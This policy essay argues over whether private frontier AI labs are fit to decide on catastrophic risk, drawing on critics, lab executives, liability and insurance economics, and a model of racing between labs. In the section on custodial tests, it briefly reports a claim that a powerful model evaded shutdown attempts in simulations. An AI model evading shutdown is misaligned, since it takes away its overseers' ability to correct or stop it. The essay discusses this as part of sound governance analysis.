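# The case that private frontier AI labs are unfit to hold civilization-scale risk

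## The claim, who makes it, and what a fit custodian would need

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several of the people who run these companies have said publicly that the systems they are building could end in catastrophe, and largely the same people decide how much of that danger to accept. Critics hold that private companies are unfit to make that decision for everyone else. Some work in AI safety research and others write from the anti-corporate left. A few used to work at the labs or sit on their boards.

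In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including loss of human control over AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names four areas of concern: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Nobody has measured the risk, and the published figures are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%, according to Mint's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put it above 10% within ten years, International Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei declines to give a number because, he says,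 the odds depend on what companies and governments do next.

### What the labs decide

Five decisions affect this risk most: whether to train a more capable model, which dangers to test it for, whether to release it, when to pause, and what to disclose. The custodian of the risk is whoever has the practical power to make these decisions, whatever their formal title.

The custodian is mostly the lab itself. Most labs publish a safety framework that says which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. On its own, a framework is a voluntary commitment that no outside body can enforce, unlike a binding rule, which is a legal duty that someone outside the company enforces with a penalty. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves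 (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

The labs have since lost some of that freedom, mainly over disclosure. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic supported and which he says are meant to make developers publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. He now also wants Congress to require outside testing of the largest models and let the government block releases. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, found that most states outside the EU and China had adopted only non-binding norms or done nothing, for fear of driving the industry elsewhere.

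Pausing is still the decision outsiders can influence least. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa ask who can require a pause, and why that decision should be left to firms that stand to gain from moving first.

### Three claims of different strength

People who call the labs unfit mean different things by it, and evidence that supports one version of the claim can be irrelevant to another.

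The mildest version of the claim is that labs should not govern themselves without outside rules. To support it, a critic has to show that a lab's own safeguards fail under pressure, or that its interests differ from the public's on something that matters. The critic also has to believe that a government can write and enforce a rule that does more good than harm, but this requires much less of a government than building the systems itself, just as aviation regulators can oversee airlines without running one.

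A stronger claim is that labs are worse custodians than public bodies would be. Misconduct by a lab is weak evidence for this claim until it is compared with how states have handled similar dangers, such as nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. The comparison also depends on which public body the critic has in mind, because a civilian research agency, a military programme and an international organisation would fail in different ways. Comparing real companies with an ideal government does not support the claim.

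The prohibition claim is that no private firm should build such systems. Its supporters need to show that a private lab would be too dangerous even under strict regulation. Some of them would have a public institution do the work. Others make a different argument, that the technology is too dangerous in any hands, and would ban it for everybody. They think a nationalised lab would be no improvement, so they can accept prohibition and reject the comparative claim. A person can also consistently accept outside rules and believe that private labs are the best available builders, which is roughly what many people inside the labs say they believe.

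### The critics

The best-known statement of the outside-rules claim comes from two former OpenAI board members, whose job was to supervise the lab. Tasha McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Helen Toner in 2021, and both left after it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argue that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, and that it failed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit all of humanity, and when it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, the nonprofit board kept control and a mandate to uphold that mission. They conclude that governments must start building effective regulation,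 but they do not ask for public ownership or a ban.

This argument is strong if OpenAI really was the most favourable case and if commercial pressure defeated its board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, disputed the second point in a reply for the same magazine. As Anderson (2024) reported in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, they cited a law firm's review, which reportedly rejected the idea that any safety concern had made replacing Altman necessary. Their point about the board's motives is fair, but much of the original argument stands. Toner and McCauley's conclusion depends on whether a mission-bound board could enforce a decision against the company's commercial interests, and a board can lack that power whatever its reasons for acting.

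The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, has a more general distrust. Sarah Myers West, one of its leaders, argues that a decade of crises in the technology industry has already shown that self-regulation does not work. She is suspicious even of labs that ask for regulation, pointing out that OpenAI's requests tend to cover only artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) or models above some threshold of capability, which leaves out everything already on sale. The institute calls its alternative "Zero Trust AI Governance". West's evidence is good on how companies treat weak rules, but because it comes mostly from earlier consumer technology, it is less useful for predicting how they would treat a danger that threatened their own staff.

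Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book on OpenAI, criticizes AI companies on grounds that do not depend on the risk of extinction or loss of control. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), she said that these companies have gathered more resources than almost anyone in history, and she called the growth of their infrastructure "aggressive and reckless". She also said there is a clear way to get the benefits of AI without accepting that kind of growth. She objects to the industry's present scale and concentration, so her position is compatible with private firms building more modest systems.

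In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds.) On the activist left, Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* asks unions, climate groups and peace movements to make democratic control of AI a central demand.

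The campaigners who want superintelligence banned include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that building it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares at above 95%, according to Arc, and the two call for a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. Their case depends mostly on that level of confidence. A reader who accepted Hinton's 10 to 20% might still want a ban, but would have to explain why strict licensing would not be enough. Torres, who shares their alarm about the present race, has criticised them for still hoping that a later, re-engineered humanity might build a safe superintelligence. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

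Some critics of the labs don't believe their warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* treats the warnings as a form of politics, and observes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. On this view, trusting the labs is dangerous because they get to define the threat and then offer themselves as the answer. This supports outside rules of some kind, but it weakens any case for prohibition that relies on the labs' own forecasts.

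### Amodei's discomfort

The person critics quote most is Amodei, who himself heads a frontier lab. In a CBS interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one", as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Two months later he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes his reasons: the companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle manipulate.

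By September 2026 he had gone further. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), a Spanish-language account of another CBS interview, reports that he called it very strange for a private company to build this technology and agreed with people who ask why a government does not. When the interviewer asked whether he would hand the company over, he said he would to the right combination of governments, then softened this to joint oversight by elected governments. He did not want a single government in charge because it could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

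Amodei's admission that his own position as a chief executive lacks legitimacy carries some weight because it appears to go against his interest, but it may also be self-serving. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused people who publicise such dangers of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hurt open competitors, and Just Security makes a similar point about large companies that ask for regulation. Whatever his motive, Amodei accepts that the labs lack a mandate and need outside checks, but not that they are incompetent, and he has not stopped building. His remarks are good evidence for the outside-rules claim, but he is closer to an opponent of the comparative claim, since he rejects the most obvious public alternative.

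### Five tests for a custodian

Five questions make it possible to weigh these arguments against one another. They apply to a ministry as much as to a company.

**Would it suffer the harm from its own failures?** Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so in a large enough disaster most of the harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people who did not make the decision. A founder would die in an extinction like anyone else, which gives him some reason for care, but he also stands to gain far more from success than the other people exposed. The argument that profit leads firms to underspend on prevention depends on firms not bearing the full harm. Officials do not easily pass this test either, since few of them are personally penalized for a catastrophe, though voters can remove them.

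A fit custodian can halt a training run or withdraw a model when the evidence turns bad, even at great expense. One obstacle is commercial competition. Mint describes labs that all believe their rivals would continue without them, and notes that Elon Musk launched his Grok model months after calling for a moratorium on such work. The other obstacle is technical, because a company can only stop a system it controls. Amodei told CBS that a sufficiently powerful model could evade attempts to shut it down, and that this had happened in simulations. The security incidents of 2026 are the main evidence for this technical problem.

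**Can anyone overrule it?** Inside a company, the check might be a mission structure, such as a controlling nonprofit or trust, that legally places the stated purpose above profit. A public benefit corporation is a weaker device because its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of those affected. A controlling shareholder, who can outvote all the other owners, can defeat either device unless the charter prevents it. Outside the company, possible checks include courts, regulators, AI security institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its models and staff). An assessor who can see a problem but cannot forbid anything does not satisfy this test. The history of OpenAI's nonprofit, the voting power of founders and the labs' lobbying against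 binding rules are all relevant to this test.

**Does it know enough?** The labs look strongest on this test. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Just Security. Around 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. These figures are old, but they show how early the expertise moved. In a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Jade Leung argued that states are ill-equipped for the task. The argument from expertise and much of the comparison between labs and governments depend on this test. The security incidents are also evidence of how well the labs understand what they have built.

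A fit custodian would need the standing to impose the risk, which knowledge cannot give it. Even the best surgeon in the country needs the patient's permission. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that private firms can help close the technical gap in governance, but only government can close the democratic one, because deciding which risks a society accepts is a question of values. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry quoted in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* (2026), asks, "Did they ask us?" Hundreds of millions of people choose to use the labs' products, but a customer cannot consent on behalf of a neighbour who bears the same danger. In polling cited by Lawfare, 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress.

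Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter of September 2026, as Global Issues reported in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). A Greek report of the letter, Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, adds his closing demand that no company should be able to decide alone which risks the world must accept, and his view that no country can regulate the technology alone. That view complicates the claim that a government would be a fitter custodian than a company. An American agency would answer to American voters, but a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries, so a national government has more standing than a company but still not enough. Critics who cite precedents for state control or propose institutions to replace the labs have to address this problem. Ranking the labs against each other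 does not help, because being more careful does not give a company more permission from the public.

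## How profit shapes a firm's spending on preventing catastrophe

A careful, well-meaning company can still spend too little on preventing a disaster, because it pays the whole cost of a precaution and gets only part of the benefit. For a lab, the cost may be money for testing and security, or sales lost while a finished model waits. The benefit is a lower chance of disaster. Most of the harm would be an externality, falling on people outside the lab, so most of the benefit goes to them, and they pay nothing for it. A firm that maximises profit stops adding precautions when another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save everyone else fifty.

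Let *x* be a firm's yearly spending on precaution, *p(x)* the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, *H* the total harm, and *h* the part of the harm that falls on the firm. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)H*, while the firm chooses the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*. If *h* is smaller than *H*, and each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, the firm spends less than is best for society. On this argument, labs will spend something on safety, possibly a lot, but still too little, so a lab's large safety team does not refute it.

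The traditional remedy is liability. If courts make a firm pay for all the harm it causes, *h* rises to equal *H* and the firm has as much reason to be careful as everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the ideal conditions for this result, including rational firms with perfect information and courts that apply the law in full. Firms must also have enough money to pay for the harm they cause.

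### A firm can lose only what it has

In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. He called this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect more than the defendant has. A firm worth $1 billion that might cause $1 billion of damage has every reason to be careful. If it might cause $50 billion of damage, it can still lose only $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to take the extra care that the other $49 billion would justify.

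Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion. Each year there is a 2% chance that its models cause a disaster costing $20 trillion, and the lab can cut that year's chance to 1% by spending $100 billion. That would cut the expected harm from $400 billion to $200 billion, saving society twice what the lab spent. But the owners can lose at most the whole company, so their own expected loss would fall only from $20 billion to $10 billion. Since they would spend $100 billion to save $10 billion, they decide against it.

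If the disaster cost $40 trillion, society's gain from the precaution would double, but the owners' gain would still be $10 billion. The lab would have to be worth $10 trillion for its owners' interest alone to justify the spending. A negligence rule, under which a firm that took proper care owes nothing, would strengthen the incentive only slightly. Spending the $100 billion would free the lab from all liability, but that liability costs it only $20 billion a year in expectation. If the precaution cost $8 billion, the lab would pay for it without being required to, so the argument applies mainly to expensive measures, such as long delays, and has little force against cheap ones.

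The example also assumes that the lab knows of a measure that halves the risk. Nobody can observe the two percentages, and more spending may not solve some safety problems. Critics who rely on this argument need to identify costly measures that labs know about and do not take. Defenders can add that a lab earns only part of the value it creates, since patients would gain far more from a faster cure than the developer would. That is a reasonable objection to delay, which postpones benefits as well as dangers, but a much weaker one to precautions such as better security, which let the lab keep selling its product.

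The invented lab is about the size of a real one. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued it at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A court could collect far less than that, because a share price reflects expected profits, and a company that had just caused a global disaster could expect few. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which a court could seize, came to $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the share sale.

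Damages would arrive too late to help in a disaster of this size. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

A rough calculation shows how much private and public interests could differ. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose it withdrew its models for three months and lost that much revenue. An owner who cared only about the company's $1.1 trillion value would break even if the withdrawal cut the chance of ruin by about 1.5 percentage points. Society would break even at less than a tenth of one percentage point if the disaster would cost $20 trillion, leaving aside customers' losses from the withdrawal.

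### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed view so far of the financial pressure on a frontier lab. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, Financial Express reported, and to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

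Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, but it is under pressure from what it has agreed to spend on computing. Its much larger headline net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is a poor guide to that pressure. About $94.3 billion of the loss is a non-cash charge that arose because Anthropic's convertible notes and similar instruments gained value along with the company, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

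Press reports have given very different totals for those agreements, mostly because they counted different things. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* took its total from a confidential draft. That total covers six partners and includes up to $84.5 billion for xAI that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice. When the public filing appeared on October 26, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reached $807 billion the same day by adding possible spending to firm commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

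At first, nobody could check these sums against an official total, because Anthropic had left the table of contractual obligations blank, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* pointed out. The company filled in the table on November 2, with a total of $895.4 billion. On November 10 it raised the total to $900.9 billion, Observer reported, and this is the best figure to use.

Anthropic may never have to pay about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total, because that portion depends on conditions such as financing and permits or sits in contracts that Anthropic has a right to end, according to Infobae. That leaves roughly $680 billion in firm commitments. The total also excludes arrangements with no fixed amount, which Infobae estimates at $125 to $150 billion and National Law Review at $150 to $175 billion. The payments run until 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September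 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

These contracts affect safety because the lab would still owe many of the payments if it stopped work. If Anthropic uses less computing than it agreed to buy from Google, it must pay the difference, and it describes its terms with Amazon as similar, Reuters reported. Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that the holder can exchange for shares) to the chip supplier Broadcom. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. A safety delay that hurt sales could therefore make borrowing more expensive.

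A bill that a lab must pay whatever it does should not affect whether it pauses, since pausing does not make the bill any bigger, unless the bill might bankrupt the company. Trout lists financial distress among the things that distort a firm's level of care. A firm close to insolvency has little left to lose from a disaster and could be rescued by a risky release. Anthropic is a long way from that position, but it would get closer if revenue stalled while the payments continued.

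A pause in training might even help Anthropic's finances at first. Serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic has more demand than its machines can meet, and a pause would free some machines for paying customers. It would hurt Anthropic's finances later if rivals kept training and released better models.

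OpenAI's finances are harder to examine. It has filed confidentially for its own share sale, and Altman has said the sale will not happen this year, Tom's Hardware reported, so investors have no public table of its obligations to compare with Anthropic's. The nearest equivalent is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan. Reuters considers it comparable in scale to Anthropic's commitments, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The two figures therefore don't show which company is under more pressure.

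### What Anthropic tells investors about its mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public purpose as the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the worked example, the duty to weigh that purpose against profit would legally protect directors if they spent the $100 billion, but would not require them to spend it. The people at risk would have no way to compel the spending.

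Experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought Anthropic's filing left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

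Amodei sounded much firmer than the prospectus on the day the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports his promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. That promise is voluntary, and investors who bought the day before had only the prospectus to go on. The prospectus is not strong evidence of Anthropic's intentions either, because companies write these documents defensively so that shareholders cannot later complain that nobody warned them.

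### Customers, reputation and staff

Profit also gives labs reasons to be careful. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reported. That gives them power over the company, since any of them could leave after a data leak or a run of deleted files. Such failures happen often enough for buyers to notice. The buyer also suffers the damage directly and can usually sue for an amount the lab can pay.

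Buyers have much less evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. The invented lab would get through ten years without a disaster about 82% of the time at a 2% yearly risk, and about 90% of the time at 1%. A customer comparing two labs with clean ten-year records could not tell that one was twice as dangerous, and would have little reason to pay to find out, since most of the protection would go to strangers. Some customers may even prefer the less safe product. Kreps asked whether labs would rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese open-source models that will probably answer anything.

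Trout comes to a similar view after surveying the economics literature. Market forces add to the pressure that liability puts on firms to guard against small risks and accidents that hurt their own customers, but market forces put too little pressure on firms to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

A lab's fear for its reputation is most effective at preventing accidents that the lab would survive. The $10 billion loss in the worked example already includes the entire company and its reputation, so reputational damage cannot be counted again. The damage would also spread to other firms. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each lab an interest in its rivals'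 safety, but it also means that the lab at fault would bear only part of the reputational damage, which is a smaller version of the externality problem.

The appeal to staff is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on profit. An employee who cares about strangers will count the full $200 billion, whoever receives it, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Anthropic's founders have also committed to donate 80% of their wealth, Boston 25 News reported. That gives them less personal reason to seek more money, although they may still want more to give away.

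But employees hold shares too. Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal. Their wealth therefore depends on the share price during the period when a costly pause would test the company. Good intentions can also fail when the danger is unfamiliar. Trout points to overconfidence in young industries and to availability bias, which is judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. No one at a lab has lived through an AI catastrophe on this scale. In the worked example, concerned staff would have to persuade the owners to give up a net $90 billion in one year, and threatening to resign might not be enough.

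### Insurance

Mandatory insurance could in principle correct the incentive, but no lab could afford the premium and no insurer could pay out $20 trillion. Suppose the law made the invented lab insure against that full loss, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $400 billion a year at a 2% risk and $200 billion at 1%, so the lab would save $200 billion by spending $100 billion, and it would take the precaution. Anthropic's revenue, by comparison, is running at about $68 billion a year.

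A realistic policy would raise the limit on what victims could collect without removing it. With $500 billion of cover on top of the lab's own $1 trillion, and a premium that rose and fell with the risk, the owners' gain from the precaution would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion. The lab has little reason to buy even that cover voluntarily, because its premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

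A firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this by leaving part of the loss with the customer, charging riskier firms more, inspecting customers, and refusing to cover the riskiest. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Their record is mixed. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risk to win market share and encouraging customers to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise.

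Even so, Trout argues that insurance has the most to add for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because markets do least to prevent those and people are worst at judging them. Most of this potential would go unused without legislation. Trout recommends a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic AI risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. The aim would be a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The law would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A single insurer would face no competitive pressure to underprice, and in a mutual each lab would have a financial reason to watch the others.

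Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research. Trout concludes that a well-designed insurance mandate could improve on liability alone, but does not compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct supervision, so it remains unclear whether a regulator would do better.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares compulsory insurance with another private scheme, in which the state licenses independent organisations to certify labs. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Under most such schemes, the developer chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers prefers insurers because they would lose their own capital if they assessed a risk badly.

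That is an advantage for regular losses, but it shrinks for rare ones. An insurer that charged half the proper premium for a 2% yearly risk would still get through most decades without a claim, and the managers who set the price might retire before one arrived. Once its capital ran out, the insurer would be as judgment-proof as the lab.

For harm that nobody could pay for afterwards, requiring the precaution in advance is more direct. Shavell treated firms' inability to pay as a reason for safety regulation, and his reasoning supports outside rules for labs. It gives less support to prohibition, because regulation could require a private lab to take the $100 billion precaution. A regulator would not need to collect $20 trillion from anyone, but it would need to know that the precaution existed and worked, and most of the people who could provide that information work at the labs.

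## How competition between labs affects safety

The hypothetical lab would spend too little on safety even if it had no competitors. Competition adds a separate problem, because a careful lab can lose to a careless one. Even owners who cared about strangers as much as about themselves might hurry if they expected a rival to build the same system with fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates the strength of this pressure in a simple mathematical model.

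### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish.

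A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expected to go bankrupt if a rival won would have a high *e* even if it didn't hate the rival.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own AI works safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is bigger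 than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity *e* of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

Racing can leave both teams worse off. At *e* = 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If an outside authority held both to full safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. A promise without enforcement would not hold, because once the leader chose full safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader would then lower its own safety level to retake the lead, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level reached 0.4. At *e* = 1, even an enforceable agreement would give the follower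 nothing, so it would have no reason to sign.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more teams usually make the race more dangerous and, surprisingly, so does more information about capability. One example assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and that enmity is 1, meaning each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the paper's formulas give no risk if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

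The finding about information is not a good argument against transparency. It concerns knowledge of each team's capabilities, whereas critics mostly want to know what precautions the labs take. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The model has one race with one finish, while real labs release a series of AI models and can learn from accidents they survive. It also gives every team the same enmity and treats more safety as always meaning less capability, although some customers pay for AI models that are easier to control. Nobody can put a number such as 0.2 on a real lab's lead, so the percentages are not forecasts. The useful prediction is that labs will take fewer precautions when the race is close and when losing would be worse for them.

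Experts regard competition between AI developers or states as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if current practices continued. The figure summarises opinion, and the study's definition of catastrophe starts at losses of $100 billion, far below a threat to civilisation. The estimate for competition fell to 10% or less when the experts assumed practical countermeasures, while five other risks stayed above 10%.

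### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

The race between labs is close. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI research cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter from models less than six months old. Delaying a new model by six months could therefore be very expensive if competitors kept releasing theirs.

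Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under competitive pressure. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

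Kaplan also argued that if Anthropic stopped while less careful labs continued, the world would be no safer and somebody else would lead, as Memorandum reports. In the race model, whether this is right depends on how many teams remain. If one of two teams drops out, the other has no rival and can take every precaution. If the leader of three drops out, the other two keep racing, and the winner's safety depends on the gap between them. If that gap is no wider than the leader's old lead, the pause does not improve safety. There are at least five frontier labs, so Kaplan's argument is plausible, but it depends on how rivals would behave, which nobody outside the labs can easily check.

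According to Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it were both leading the field and facing a material catastrophic risk. This fits the race model, in which a team with a big lead has room to be careful. But if every lab adopted the same condition, at most one of them would ever have to pause, and the labs might not agree on which one. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, but six weeks later thezvi judged that it had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

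The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Those conditions would slow a decline in standards, but the least careful lab could still lower the standard that others measure themselves against.

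In its older charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In the model's terms, OpenAI promised to set enmity to zero for certain rivals. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both close enough and trustworthy enough, and no outsider could force it to do so.

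In its prospectus, Anthropic maintains Kaplan's position against slowing down alone, though it will admit embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs. It warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Thezvi reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This combination of possibly too little time for testing and an expectation of losing if it falls behind closely matches the problem the race model describes.

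### The labs ask for a common pace

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In a post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept developing during a pause might take the lead, according to 杨 in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*.

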